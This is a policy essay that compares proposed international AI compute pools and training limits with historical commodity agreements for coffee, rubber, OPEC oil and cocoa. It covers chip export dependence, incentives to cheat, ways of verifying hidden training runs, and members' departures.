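Distance from the frontier depends on time as well as spending, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range: five to fourteen months). At that pace, a result that takes $1.1 billion of computing in 2026 would take about $390 million a year later and $140 million after two years, even if chips get no cheaper. A pool that starts late can therefore reach last year's frontier for much less than the leaders paid. Outsiders can do the same, which keeps free models close to the frontier and makes the pool's model less worth owning.

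Some members would still prefer the pool's model to a free one. A defense ministry may not trust a Chinese model, even if it ran the model on its own machines, and the developers of free models could stop publishing them. These concerns could keep a pool going after its model had fallen behind the free ones, but they apply to a small part of governments' AI use. A hospital or tax office has less reason to accept a worse model.

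Outsiders' success would hurt the members of a compute pool less than it hurt the members of the sugar agreement. Cuba's sugar industry suffered widespread bankruptcy while its rivals expanded. If American or Chinese laboratories publish a better model than the pool's, the members lose the money they have spent, but their companies and hospitals can use the better model. The members may therefore end up better off than they expected even if the pool breaks up.

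### What outsiders gain from a limit on training

A restriction agreement is closer to the coffee and rubber agreements. If the members stop their companies from training models above some size, those companies buy fewer chips, and chip makers have more to sell to everyone else. Some researchers move abroad, and customers who want the strongest model buy it from an outsider. Outsiders gain even if they do nothing new, and the gain gives them a reason to do more.

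By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, an agreement that left out only China would have covered about 86 percent of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025, close to Brazil's share of coffee in 1905. In the coffee market, that share would have kept outsiders harmless for years. It would protect an AI pool less, because the harm an outsider does to the pool is not in proportion to its size. A small coffee exporter lowers the world price slightly, but a single outsider with a stronger model than the members' would end their monopoly.

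By Forethought's threshold of 10^27 operations, that might take little computing. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second and typically achieves 30 to 40 percent of that in training. At 40 percent, the 231,000 H100-equivalents that the middle-power memo attributes to China in October 2025 could complete a run of that size in about four months. China would have had to use all of them at once, but it has been adding chips since.

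The limit also weakens among members as the computing needed for a given ability falls. If that amount halves every eight months, a model trained with 10^27 operations in 2028 would be about as capable as one trained with 8 × 10^27 in 2026. To keep models below the same level of ability, members would have to lower the threshold to an eighth of its original level in two years. Each cut would bring more of their own companies under the limit and require a new sacrifice, much like a cut in a coffee quota.

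Brazil could not stop Colombia from planting coffee, but Forethought's founders could deny chips to countries that broke the limit. Outsiders would then have to build their own chip industry. That would be slow, so their response, like that of the rubber planters, would be small at first and larger later.

The outcome therefore depends on how long the limit has to last. The Stevenson plan ran for six years, about as long as a rubber tree takes to mature. If an AI project needed only three or four years to finish its work safely, outsiders might not have time to replace the chips they were denied. Forethought's arrangement could run until 2045, which would give outsiders nearly two decades. Offering them access to the project's models and a share of its profits weakens their reason to compete, but a government that wants an independent capability may refuse, as Japan did when it expanded its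 own sugar production.

### Buying chips from a non-member

Tin producers dug their own ore, but a compute pool without the United States would have to buy nearly all its advanced chips from American companies, and the American government could block the sales. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, using Dutch machines and South Korean memory, but American export law also covers chips made abroad with American technology or software, which includes almost every advanced AI chip. The United States would therefore be both the pool's main supplier and its competitor.

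In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule on AI chip exports that would have divided a European pool. Eighteen allies, including ten EU members, could buy freely. Most other countries, including Poland and the other sixteen EU members, could receive about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, unless a company obtained special authorization. One European gigafactory would need about 100,000 chips, twice the national allowance. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before exporters had to comply.

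The June 2026 cut-off came closer to a real test. Anthropic had given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, Winter-Levy reports, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, including the partner countries' access, and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also appeared to press OpenAI into limiting access to its newest model. It later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

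That episode concerned models, and an embargo on chips would be less abrupt. A model on the supplier's servers stops working for a customer as soon as the supplier blocks access, but chips in the pool's own data center would keep running. The harm would come from losing new deliveries. Suppose a pool matched the leaders' largest training run when deliveries stopped, and the leaders' runs then grew 2.4-fold a year in both computing and cost. The pool could manage a run 42 percent as large as theirs after one year and 7 percent as large after three. It could still use its existing models, and it might keep most of its value for members who cared more about secure service than about frontier models.

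Stockpiling chips would help little because they become outdated in storage, whereas a buffer stock of tin keeps its physical value for decades. Buying Chinese chips would replace one supplier that can cut the pool off with another, and might provoke the American embargo that the pool feared. A chip designed in Europe or Canada would probably still need American design software and a factory in Taiwan.

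The pool would depend on American chips roughly as the United States depended on foreign-controlled rubber in 1923, when Hoover worried about the supply. His government was rich and determined, but it still took the Second World War for the country to produce synthetic rubber on a large scale. A pool that tried to replace American chips would face a harder technical problem with less money. Washington might still hesitate to restrict chip sales because, as with rubber, every restriction gives customers a reason to pay for alternatives, and Nvidia earns a great deal from those customers.

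Members could also threaten to retaliate. Winter-Levy advises middle powers to find chokepoints in the supply chain, which would be valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable when AI is most dangerous to those countries. The Netherlands has the strongest chokepoint because ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But some of ASML's key parts come from its American subsidiaries, so Washington could retaliate in turn. Withholding new machines would also take many months to reduce chip output, while a chip embargo would stop the pool's next delivery immediately. Japan and South Korea would add leverage if they joined.

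The United States could control a pool without an embargo by licensing each delivery of chips and attaching conditions, such as a maximum number of chips at one site or a ban on training above a certain size. Even if the pool's members had accepted no limits on one another, they would then operate under limits set by a country outside the pool. Commodity agreements had trouble with outsiders who supplied too much, but a compute pool could also have trouble with an outsider that supplied too little, and its members would have no vote on the amount.

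### Evidence that would settle the question

For a capacity-sharing pool, the most useful figure would be the share of its members' AI use that the pool's model handles. If that share rises while hospitals, ministries and companies in member countries can choose freely, outsiders are not undoing the pool. A falling share would be a warning sign, as it was for Brazil in the coffee market, though Brazil's decline took decades to show. The pool could publish its share every quarter, and members could agree in advance to stop training new models and use the data centers for something else if the share fell below a set level.

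How far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones matters more before a pool exists. Public benchmarks are a weak guide to this lag because developers can train models to do well on them. A prospective pool could test each new open-weight model on its members' own tasks and record how many months it took to match the leaders. If the gap stayed above a year through several generations, the pool would have a product worth paying for. If it stayed at three months, the case for a pool would depend on security and trust, and members should budget for it as they do for defense.

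Evidence on a training limit is harder to get, since nobody has imposed one across countries. The relevant elasticity is how much outsiders expand because of the limit. As in the sugar case, growth that would have happened anyway can easily look like a response. Observers would need records of the largest outside training runs for several years before the limit as well as after it. They would also need to know how much an outsider could achieve with the chips the members failed to block.

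A group of middle powers could cheaply test whether they can rely on American chips by asking Washington for a license to buy, say, 25,000 of them, delivered over three years, for a joint facility outside US control. A refusal would be clear evidence against building a larger pool on American hardware. Approval would be weaker evidence in favor, because Washington might tolerate a small project and still block a serious competitor. A binding commitment to supply several generations of chips, with compensation if the United States broke it, would be stronger evidence, but no government outside the United States appears to have one.

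## Would members cheat?

Even with reliable chips and a good model, a pool would fall apart if its members broke their promises to one another. Coffee offers the fullest record of governments trying to catch each other cheating. Exporting and importing countries kept export quotas in force for about 16 of the 26 years from 1963 to 1989, and the economist Jay Coggins calls their treaty the exemplar among commodity agreements.

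### How governments policed the coffee quotas

From 1957, coffee producers tried to limit exports on their own through a series of short agreements. Singh's *International Coffee Agreement, 1968* (1968) considers the absence of the importing countries a main weakness of these agreements, because nobody could enforce a quota without the importers. An exporting government had a reason to understate its shipments, but the customs office in New York or Hamburg had little reason to do so.

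The United States bought about half of the world's coffee imports and had long opposed commodity agreements. The Kennedy administration changed course because it feared that economic failure in Latin America would help communism spread there, according to Foli's *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (1995). American coffee companies supported the change because they wanted secure supplies. The 1962 treaty therefore included importing countries, whose customs officers would do much of the policing.

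Negotiators started with a formula for the first quotas. Each country could choose either two or four recent years of its exportable crop as its base. The formula then cut the base by a percentage that rose with size, up to 12 percent for countries above 2 million bags of 60 kilograms, and 30 percent for Brazil. So many governments won exceptions that only Colombia's quota followed the formula. Each year the members' council estimated how much coffee the importers needed and divided it according to the agreed shares.

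The quotas covered only sales to established markets, mainly Western Europe and North America. Exporters could sell any amount to "new markets" such as Japan, Poland and the Soviet Union, where people drank little coffee but might come to drink more. Much of the surplus went there at a discount. From 1963 to 1965, a bag cost an average of $48.80 in Western Europe and North America and $32.90 in the poorer new markets.

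Traders bought coffee where it was cheap and shipped it to markets where it was expensive, a trade known as "tourist coffee". *The World Coffee Market and the International Coffee Agreement* (Pieterse and Silvis, 1988) reports that Aruba and Morocco appeared to be large exporters although neither grew coffee.

The treaty's first defense was a certificate of origin, which showed whose quota a shipment used up. Importing members were supposed to reject any member's coffee that arrived without one. Some exporters sent invalid certificates and argued that the treaty didn't require certificates to be valid. The United States was slow to pass the necessary law, so the system didn't work fully until 1965. In the following coffee year, as much as 2.5 million bags of tourist coffee still got through, about 5 percent of a year's quotas.

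The council then began issuing each exporter just enough stamps every quarter to cover its quota, and importers refused coffee without them. An exporting country could print as many certificates as it liked, but the stamps came from the coffee organization in London. The council also limited members' purchases from non-members to the 1960–62 average.

Instead of evading its quota, a country with a large harvest could ask for a waiver, and the council granted many. The council was also lenient with countries that had exported too much, which Singh thought had virtually the same effect as raising their quotas. The leniency probably helped to keep members in the agreement, but they also learned from it that their quotas were negotiable.

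Members let the quotas lapse in December 1972, after the dollar lost value and exporters wanted to sell more to make up for it. Then a frost in 1975 destroyed or damaged about half of Brazil's coffee trees. The New York price of Brazilian coffee rose from 68 cents a pound that July to $3.69 in April 1977, and farmers in many countries planted more. Their new trees were bearing fruit by the time quotas returned in October 1980.

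### Cheap sales outside the agreement

By the mid-1980s the coffee agreement had 75 members, which produced 99 percent of the world's coffee and drank about 85 percent of it. Its quotas applied only to sales among members. Pieterse and Silvis give the figures in millions of bags.

| Coffee year | Total quota | Exports to members | Exports to non-members | Non-members' share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
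| 1980/81 | 51.4 | 51.6 | 7.8 | 13.1% |
| 1981/82 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 9.0 | 14.1% |
| 1982/83 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 10.5 | 16.0% |
| 1983/84 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 14.3% |
| 1984/85 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 11.4 | 16.5% |

As a group, the coffee exporters kept almost exactly to their quotas, and their sales to members never differed from their combined quota by more than 1.5 percent. They sold the surplus to non-members, who by mid-1984 were paying half the members' price. In 1984/85 Indonesia sold 2.6 million bags outside the agreement, about as much as its quota let it sell to members.

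Some of this coffee came back to member countries illegally. By one estimate it was 3 million bags, about 5 percent of what members were importing legally. Colombia's coffee growers disputed that the leak was large. The Federación Nacional de Cafeteros' *Informe al XLVI Congreso Nacional de Cafeteros*, written some months after the quotas ended, argued that such a wide price gap could not have lasted if much coffee had leaked. The growers wanted quotas back, so they had a motive to play the problem down, but their argument is reasonable.

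Even a 5 percent leak could do damage, however. By an estimate that Foli cites, coffee drinkers would buy another 5 percent only if the price dropped by about a quarter. The council could prevent the price drop by cutting quotas, but then honest exporters would sell less because others had cheated.

Under the 1983 treaty, a country that exceeded its quota would have its later quotas cut by 110 percent of the excess. On a third offense, it would also lose its vote and might be expelled. The organization failed to impose these penalties, and they did not cover discounted sales to non-members, which were legal. A 1985 rule required exporters to charge non-members as much as members, and the price gap narrowed at first.

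### Why the quotas ended in July 1989

Akiyama and Varangis (1989), in *Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's Export Quota System*, built a model of the coffee market for the World Bank and ran it for 1981 to 1985 with and without quotas. In the model, quotas steadied the price but reduced the inflation-adjusted export income of most producing countries, with exceptions such as Brazil and Colombia. A very large exporter lowers the price of its own coffee whenever it sells more, so it gains little from extra sales. A small exporter hardly affects the price, so it mainly loses sales under a quota.

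Brazil nevertheless held about 30 percent of the total quota year after year. When a drought raised prices, the members suspended quotas in February 1986. Prices soon fell again, but in September seven producing countries demanded larger shares, and for the first time the importers actively intervened in how the quota was divided. The members could not agree, and quotas did not return until October 1987.

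Besides objecting to Brazil's share, the United States complained that members were in effect subsidizing coffee drinkers in the Soviet bloc by an estimated $110 million a year. American tastes had also changed. Foli reports that shops more than tripled their sales of gourmet coffee between 1983 and 1989, to an estimated $675 million. Each country grows the beans that suit its climate, so fixed national shares kept the mix of beans from changing with demand, and importers said they could not get enough of the better ones.

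The United States wanted a universal quota covering sales to every destination, which would have closed the loophole. Producers objected that it would push more coffee onto the members' market and that they could not enforce it. Colombia and others proposed separate quotas for members and non-members, with exporters storing the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact* reported on July 1, 1989, that more than a year of negotiations had failed to resolve the differences between Brazil and the United States. The pact broke down on July 4. The Colombian growers named the fight over quota shares as the immediate cause.

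Brazilian coffee fell from $1.15 a pound in June to 78 cents in July. The Colombian growers projected that exporters would lose $3.7 billion over the first year. They estimated that consumers in member countries would save only $1.4 billion even if shops cut their prices by 18 percent, while traders, processors and retailers would keep an extra $1.9 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Grounds for a Price War* (1993), Brazil exported 17.2 million bags in 1989 and 20.8 million in 1991, while the year's highest New York price dropped from $1.29 to 83 cents. At those prices, Brazil's coffee earned 22 percent less in 1991 despite the higher exports.

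The growth in production that strained the coffee agreement before 1989 came largely from members such as Indonesia, Honduras and India. Some accounts wrongly blame the United States or Vietnam. *The Modern Coffee Crisis* (Smith 2004) says the agreement collapsed after the United States pulled out as the Cold War ended. The end of the Cold War did weaken the American motive for paying more for coffee, but the United States left the coffee organization only in October 1993, four years after the quotas ended. Vietnam began growing a great deal of cheap coffee in the 1990s, too late to have broken the pact.

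Cheating on quotas mattered less than the cheap sales the rules allowed. An AI agreement that limited commercial training but exempted military data centers, or counted only the newest chips, would risk the same problem.

### OPEC's quotas

Oil ought to be easier to police than coffee because, as Quill notes, many more countries grow coffee, and its production cycle cannot change quickly. But OPEC has no importing members, so it lacks the customs officers who made the coffee stamps work.

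OPEC began setting quotas for individual members in 1982. In a 2014 article, *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that members exceeded their quotas 96 percent of the time from 1982 to 2009. Some producers have also exceeded their quotas more recently. In July 2024 Iraq and two members of the wider OPEC+ group, Kazakhstan and Russia, submitted schedules for cuts to offset their overproduction in the first half of that year. In 2025 Kazakhstan pumped around 1.8 million barrels a day against a quota of about 1.5 million, as foreign companies expanded its largest field.

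Saudi Arabia has often cut its own oil output to offset overproduction by other OPEC members. Its output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985, while other members exceeded their quotas. Then it stopped cutting and regained its customers, and the oil price fell by more than half within a year. The economists James Griffin and William Neilson argued in 1994 that Saudi Arabia afterward tolerated small violations and punished large ones by raising its own output. It can do this because its oil is cheap to produce and it keeps spare capacity. The coffee agreement had no such enforcer. Brazil had large stocks, but dumping them would have hurt Brazil more than anyone.

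OPEC's effect on output is a separate question from whether its members obey their quotas. A country can meet a quota that merely matches what it planned to produce, or break one while still producing less than it otherwise would. Colgan ran four tests and found little evidence that membership affects how much oil a country produces. He thinks OPEC mainly brings its members prestige.

Almoguera, Douglas and Herrera (2011) found some periods of collusion between 1974 and 2004, but on average OPEC's members behaved like large producers competing with one another and with producers outside the group. However, Saudi Arabia clearly held back oil in the early 1980s, and the OPEC+ countries agreed to withhold almost 10 million barrels a day when the pandemic cut demand in 2020.

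OPEC's survival is therefore weak evidence that sovereign members keep their promises. Baffes and colleagues are right that OPEC has endured, but that may be partly because it requires little of most members and relies on one rich member to do the costly part.

### When keeping a promise pays

Economists model this kind of problem as a repeated game, in which the same players meet repeatedly and each player's actions affect what the others do later. Suppose a member earns C in each period while everyone cooperates. If it cheats, it earns a larger amount, G, in each of the d periods before the others find out. Cooperation then collapses, and the member earns N, which is less than C, in every later period. The member values earnings in the next period δ times as much as earnings in the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1.

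Keeping the promise forever is worth C / (1 − δ). Cheating is worth [G(1 − δ^d) + N × δ^d] / (1 − δ). Comparing the two, members keep the promise when

δ^d ≥ (G − C) / (G − N)

The right side is a cheat's extra earnings per period, divided by the drop in its earnings once the others find out. Suppose a member earns C = 10 per period by complying, G = 14 by cheating undetected, and N = 6 after the others find out. The threshold is then 4/8, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, a detection lag of six periods is short enough to deter cheating, because 0.9^6 is 0.53, but seven is too long, because 0.9^7 is 0.48. An honest member earns 100 in total, while a cheat earns about 97 with a six-period lag and about 102 with a seven-period lag. At δ = 0.7, only a one-period lag deters cheating.

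Better options outside the agreement also make cheating more attractive. In the last column of this table, N rises from 6 to 8, which raises the threshold to 0.67.

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Longest safe lag if N = 6 | Longest safe lag if N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 periods | 7 periods |
| 0.9 | 6 periods | 3 periods |
| 0.8 | 3 periods | 1 period |
| 0.7 | 1 period | 1 period |

If a member's payoff without the agreement (N) reaches its payoff under it (C), even quick detection won't deter cheating, because the member loses nothing when the agreement ends. If the World Bank model was right, some small coffee exporters were close to that position in the early 1980s. Export stamps could not give their governments more to lose from a collapse.

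The condition also assumes that the other members punish the violations they discover. Suppose they ignore half of them. After discovery, a cheat then earns 14 in half of cases and 6 in the rest, an average of 10, which is what an honest member earns. It also keeps what it gained before discovery, so detection deters nobody, however fast it is. The coffee organization had this problem with overshipments because it did not impose its penalties.

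Cheating is often discovered by chance rather than after a fixed delay. If the other members catch a cheat with probability p in each period, the promise holds when p ≥ (1 − δ)(G − C) / [δ(C − N)]. With the original numbers, p must be at least 11 percent at δ = 0.9 and 43 percent at δ = 0.7. Fairly patchy inspection can therefore keep a patient government honest, but one that expects to lose the next election needs close monitoring.

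### Giving less than promised

The example's numbers also fit a capacity-sharing scheme, where members cheat by contributing late or badly. Suppose a country pays 4 a year for the pool's models, which are worth 14 a year to it, so its net gain is 10. With American models, its net gain would be 6. If it stops paying but keeps using the pool's models, its net gain rises from 10 to 14.

Missed payments are easy to notice. When the US Congress cut nearly all of its contribution to the ITER fusion reactor for 2008, the partners could see the cut in the budget. If partners notice a missed payment after a year, the promise to pay should hold even at δ = 0.7, provided they respond by cutting off the service. A pool that runs the model centrally can do this by closing an account, but if every member has a copy, a country that stops paying keeps a working model and loses only the later versions. The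 partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose leaves this choice to its founders, and the choice may matter more for enforcement than the voting rules do.

Inadequate contributions of chips and staff are harder to prove. A country could promise 10,000 chips, connect them, and leave them idle half the time because its own companies are using the power. It could also supply what it promised and never replace it. If the pool's needs grow 2.4-fold a year, chips that covered a tenth of them at the start would cover about 4 percent after a year and less than 2 percent after two. The remedy is to record completed work in standard units and raise the promised amount every year. Researchers' work has no similar measure. A government that keeps its best researchers in its own laboratories can always say that they did not want to move, so a pool would do better to collect cash and hire researchers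 itself.

The coffee agreement had a similar problem. Exporters that could not fill their quotas were supposed to say so six months before the end of the year, so that others could supply the coffee. Pieterse and Silvis report that governments were reluctant to admit a shortfall because doing so weakened their case in the next quota negotiations. A compute pool that cuts a member's votes as soon as the member reports a delay would learn of fewer delays in advance. The pool could instead accept early notice without penalty and cut votes only when the work fails to arrive.

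### Hiding a large training run

Restriction agreements raise the harder question of whether a country could secretly train a model above the limit, such as the 10^27 operations in Forethought's draft treaty. A run of that size would occupy about 79,000 H100 chips for a year at 40 percent of their peak speed. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they would draw about 110 megawatts. That much power implies a large industrial site with its own power connection, and satellite images, electricity records and shipping documents would offer clues to its existence. Inspectors would still have to show that the chips were training a model rather than running one.

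Cheating gets easier to hide over time. Epoch AI's estimate implies that the computing needed for a given AI ability falls to an eighth in two years. If so, about 10,000 chips and 14 megawatts would then be enough, and many ordinary data centers could conceal an operation of that size.

Scher and colleagues would track the chips and check what their owners use them for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, looks at six verification methods, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. They conclude that governments could eventually use several largely independent methods to check one another's compliance, but that engineers still have to build and stress-test much of the technology. Finke's proposal involves less verification because it relies mainly on members' concern for their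 reputations.

The most ambitious idea is to build verification into the chip itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added processor that lets others verify what the chip has done and will do. The processor could, for instance, confirm that a training run followed agreed rules, and in some versions block a run that did not. An international body would approve the design, monitor production and keep a register of chips, factories and data centers.

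Rival governments would have to trust the guarantee processor, and any of them might suspect a back door. One solution is for two blocs to each build their own processor, with everything passing through both and the device locking if their outputs differ. Another is for each bloc to make the protective casing for the chips the other uses, so that each has a reason to make it hard to open. Coffee importers were in a similar position, since they were checking other countries' exports.

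To catch tampering at the factory, Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing about one device in a thousand. If a government slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the testers would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. With 100, the chance would be under 10 percent, just short of the 11 percent that the example requires at δ = 0.9. A hundred chips would need about 800 years to complete a run of 10^27 operations, so sampling protects a training limit well, assuming the tests recognize a compromised device. It does much less to stop theft. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful trained model out of the system.

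The chips already sold are a bigger gap because they have no such processor. By Abecassis and colleagues' count, the United States and China together had the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s in October 2025. Aarne and Petrie would register the existing stock and have national intelligence agencies look for undeclared data centers, though they accept that small amounts of computing would escape. Members of the coffee agreement could tolerate a few percent of tourist coffee because each extra bag did only a little harm. Whether an AI agreement can tolerate a few percent of hidden chips depends on what someone could do with them.

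### Why a decisive lead breaks the formula

The threat of collapse deters cheating only if collapse would hurt the cheater. A secretly trained model might give its owner a lead so large that the other members could no longer punish it. The owner might outcompete their companies or defend itself against anything they tried, and so never receive the low payoff N. If a cheater earned 14 while hidden and 20 afterward, it would do better than an honest member in every period, so it would cheat however much it valued future payoffs.

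A member need not be certain of winning to cheat. Suppose a lead would be worth 30 a period and a failed attempt would bring the usual collapse, worth 6. If the chance of success exceeds one in six, the cheat can expect more after discovery than the 10 a period it would get by complying, so quick detection does not deter it.

Inspectors would have to find the run and stop it before the model was finished. If they needed three months, a member that cheated with a year-long run would gain little, but they would discover a two-month run too late. A coffee exporter that shipped too much could in principle have the excess, plus another 10 percent, deducted from its next quota, but members cannot take back what a cheat has learned from a finished model.

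People disagree about whether such leads are possible. Open-weight models were only about three months behind the best models in late 2025, which suggests that leads in AI have been short. But that record comes from companies that sell their models publicly, so rivals can study them. A secret project that used its model to speed up its own research might pull further ahead. Forethought's proposed limit on automated AI research addresses this danger.

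Suspicion alone can weaken an agreement. Suppose each member thinks there is a 10 percent chance in every period that somebody else's hidden project will succeed and leave it with nothing. A member with δ = 0.9 then values the next period 0.81 times as much as the current one, and the longest safe detection lag falls from six periods to three. Regular inspections would help even if they never caught anyone, because a member that can see the others are honest has less reason to start a secret project.

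## What happens when a member leaves?

Members that no longer want to keep a promise can give notice and leave instead of cheating. The natural rubber agreement ended this way in 1999, while it still had about 140,000 tonnes of rubber in its warehouses, so it shows how departures affect a scheme that is still operating.

### How the rubber agreement worked

Governments concluded the first rubber treaty in 1979 and replaced it with similar ones in 1987 and 1995. According to UNCTAD's *Evaluation of the International Natural Rubber Agreements of 1979, 1987 and 1995* (1997), the first treaty's seven exporting members accounted for about 95 percent of world exports, and its importing members for about three quarters of world imports. Its buffer stock could hold up to 550,000 tonnes, and exporters and importers split the cost equally, in cash.

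The manager bought and sold based on a reference price, at first 210 cents a kilo in a unit that combined the Malaysian and Singapore currencies. The manager could buy when the market price was 15 percent below the reference (178.5 cents) and had to buy at 20 percent below (168 cents). Similarly, the manager could sell at 15 percent above (241.5 cents) and had to sell at 20 percent above (252 cents). The council reviewed the reference price every 18 months. If the market price had averaged more than 15 percent above or below the reference for six months, the reference moved 5 percent in the same direction unless the council chose another figure. A deadlock in the council therefore could not keep these buying and selling prices far from the market price for long.

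For years this worked well at the lower end of the price band. The price fell by 35 percent in the agreement's first year, and the manager bought 273,000 tonnes between October 1981 and January 1983. The stock had reached 357,000 tonnes by the end of 1985, and the manager sold all of it when prices recovered. The manager bought nearly 222,000 tonnes more between 1990 and 1993 for $190 million and sold them over three months in 1994, for a profit of $11.5 million after storage costs. UNCTAD attributes this success to the agreement's broad membership, its flexible band and members' full and timely payments. The ceiling was weaker, as with tin. After the stock ran out in September 1994, the price climbed to a record 372 cents.

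Exporters were still unhappy. The reference price was 206.68 cents in 1995, lower than in 1980, although wages and other costs had risen for fifteen years. Exporters had asked for a much higher price and a narrower band in 1985, and for similar changes in 1994. Importers replied that the stock was meant to smooth prices around the market trend. Thailand could tolerate low prices because its exports grew by 8.8 percent a year from 1980 to 1994. Malaysia's export earnings from raw rubber fell by 7 percent a year over almost the same period.

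### The Asian crisis and three departures

Thailand stopped defending its currency in July 1997, and the Malaysian and Indonesian currencies soon fell too. The treaty set its price band in Malaysian and Singapore currency, so the floor fell in US dollars. Suppose a US dollar bought 2.50 of the treaty's units before the crisis and 3.57 afterward. The price at which the manager had to buy, by then about 165 cents in the treaty's unit, would drop from 66 US cents to 46. Rubber that fell from 80 to 56 US cents would still cost 200 cents in the treaty's unit, so the manager would have no reason to buy.

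The actual fall was that size. *Rubber producers seek price support* (1998), from the British farming news service FWi, put it at 30 percent in dollars over the year to August 1998. Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia complained that the manager acted slowly and that devaluation had made the buying price too low anyway. Their governments had to pay for imports and foreign debts in dollars.

The World Bank gives a harsher account, in which the rules perversely released stock into the weak market. The quantities do not fit this account well. The manager had sold everything by September 1994 and could not legally buy between the end of 1995 and February 1997, so there was little or nothing to release when the crisis began. The stock was about 30,000 tonnes in July 1998, according to FWi's *Thai withdrawal threat to INRO* (1998), and had grown to 140,000 by October 1999. The currency link seems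 to have caused harm by delaying purchases.

The departures took more than a year. In July 1998 Thailand was considering leaving, and in August producers threatened that the largest exporters would withdraw unless the organization raised its buying price. According to Gilbert's chapter for Prakash, Malaysia gave notice first, followed by Sri Lanka and Thailand. European Rubber Journal's *INRO finally bites the dust* (1999) reported that Thailand's notice was official by mid-April 1999. Malaysia began buying rubber itself that May. The council could not persuade Thailand to stay, and on September 30 it voted to end the agreement, effective October 13.

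Under the last treaty, the three members that left accounted for 63 percent of world exports and owed roughly a third of the money for the stock. Indonesia, with 31 percent of exports, had not given notice to leave. Indonesia and the importers could have continued the agreement, but they would then have paid to support the price of Thai and Malaysian rubber.

The members that left the rubber agreement wanted more price support. FWi's *Thai withdrawal ends rubber pact* (1999) says the agreement broke down because key members wanted it to set prices rather than smooth them. In September 1999 Thailand and Malaysia agreed to hold their stocks off the market until the price passed 80 US cents a kilo. In 2002 they and Indonesia cut exports by 10 percent. By then Vietnam, which was outside the group, had doubled its output in six years.

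The organization's rules allowed three years to sell its stock, and in December 1999 delegates expected to spread the sale from January 2000 to June 2001. By Gilbert's figures, rubber prices fell relative to those of other commodities, to 7 percent below their level in the agreement's last full year, then rose to 50 percent above it two years later. The orderly sale spared rubber producers a slump like the one that followed the end of the coffee quotas.

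### Departures from OPEC

OPEC has lost members repeatedly since the 1990s, and several of them came back.

| Country | Departure | Main reason | Effect on the other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 1992; returned 2007; left again 2020 | Fees, and a wish to pump more | Hardly any |
| Gabon | 1995; returned 2016 | Fees that were high for its size | Hardly any |
| Indonesia | 2009; returned and left again in 2016 | Had become a net importer; later refused to cut output | Hardly any |
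| Qatar | 2019 | Concentrating on gas, amid a quarrel with Saudi Arabia | Small; it pumped about 2 percent of OPEC's oil |
| Angola | 2024 | A lower quota than it wanted | Small; its output hardly changed in the next year |
| United Arab Emirates | 2026 | Years of tension with other members, partly over its quota | The loss of a major producer; Iraq soon threatened to follow |

The UAE had plenty of cheap oil and far more capacity than its quota let it use. In 2021 it blocked an agreement on output until other members raised the baseline for its quota. That concession delayed its exit from OPEC by about five years. Atkinson (2026), in *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit*, argues that years of growing tension had signaled the departure, although it shocked markets at first.

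Iraq then threatened in June 2026 to leave OPEC unless it got a higher quota, according to Lenta.ru's *Еще одна страна захотела покинуть ОПЕК* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At a meeting on November 29, Iraq held up a review of members' production capacity that would help set output for 2027, and the wider OPEC+ group set no clear policy for that year. The National's *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (2026) reports that Iraq wanted a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day.

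Ya Libnan's *Iraq considering suspending OPEC membership* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that American officials urged Iraq's prime minister that summer to consider leaving OPEC, while ExxonMobil and Chevron planned new investments in Iraq. Washington was also pushing Venezuela to leave and had stopped it from paying its dues. *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026) reported on December 2 that Iraq's oil ministry denies that the country plans to suspend its membership or has a dispute with Saudi Arabia. Venezuela had not left either, and *Leaving OPEC won't give Venezuela its oil back* (Bakr, 2026) argues that leaving would lose it political leverage without raising its production much.

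This is close to Leicht's fear that Washington would offer one member of a middle-power AI project investment in return for defecting. The oil case suggests that such pressure can disrupt a group even when the member stays, because Iraq could stall decisions while the others wondered whether it would leave.

### The countries that never joined the cocoa agreement

The United States, the largest cocoa consumer, declined to join the 1972 cocoa agreement and stayed out of later ones. It had accepted higher coffee prices for the sake of its Latin American allies, but Gilbert suggests it may have cared less about West Africa. Ivory Coast, by then the largest producer, refused to sign the 1980 agreement because it thought the floor price was too low. American officials thought the prices were too high, so no price band could have brought both countries in.

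Their absence also left the fund short of money. A levy on members' cocoa trade paid for the buffer stock, so cocoa shipped from Ivory Coast to the United States brought in nothing. Ivory Coast did join the 1986 agreement, but the IMF notes that by 1988 the organization could no longer finance its purchases. Low membership was not the only problem, and Gilbert thinks the agreement also aimed for too high a price.

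A country that never joins leaves no sudden budget gap, and the others can plan without it. But without that country, the scheme may be too small to matter from the start. A middle-power AI pool would probably lack the United States, and the founding members in Forethought's proposal would not include Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. Middle powers could attract the United States by giving it control, but then the pool would lose its appeal to governments that want independence from Washington.

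### Who leaves, when, and who follows

The UAE fits Gilbert's description of low-cost producers as the least committed to controls. Thailand was large and expanding, but Malaysia, whose export volumes were shrinking, gave notice first. Both countries wanted a higher price. Most of the countries that left OPEC were small, and some resented the fee. Strong members are therefore not always the first to leave, but their departure hurts the remaining members most.

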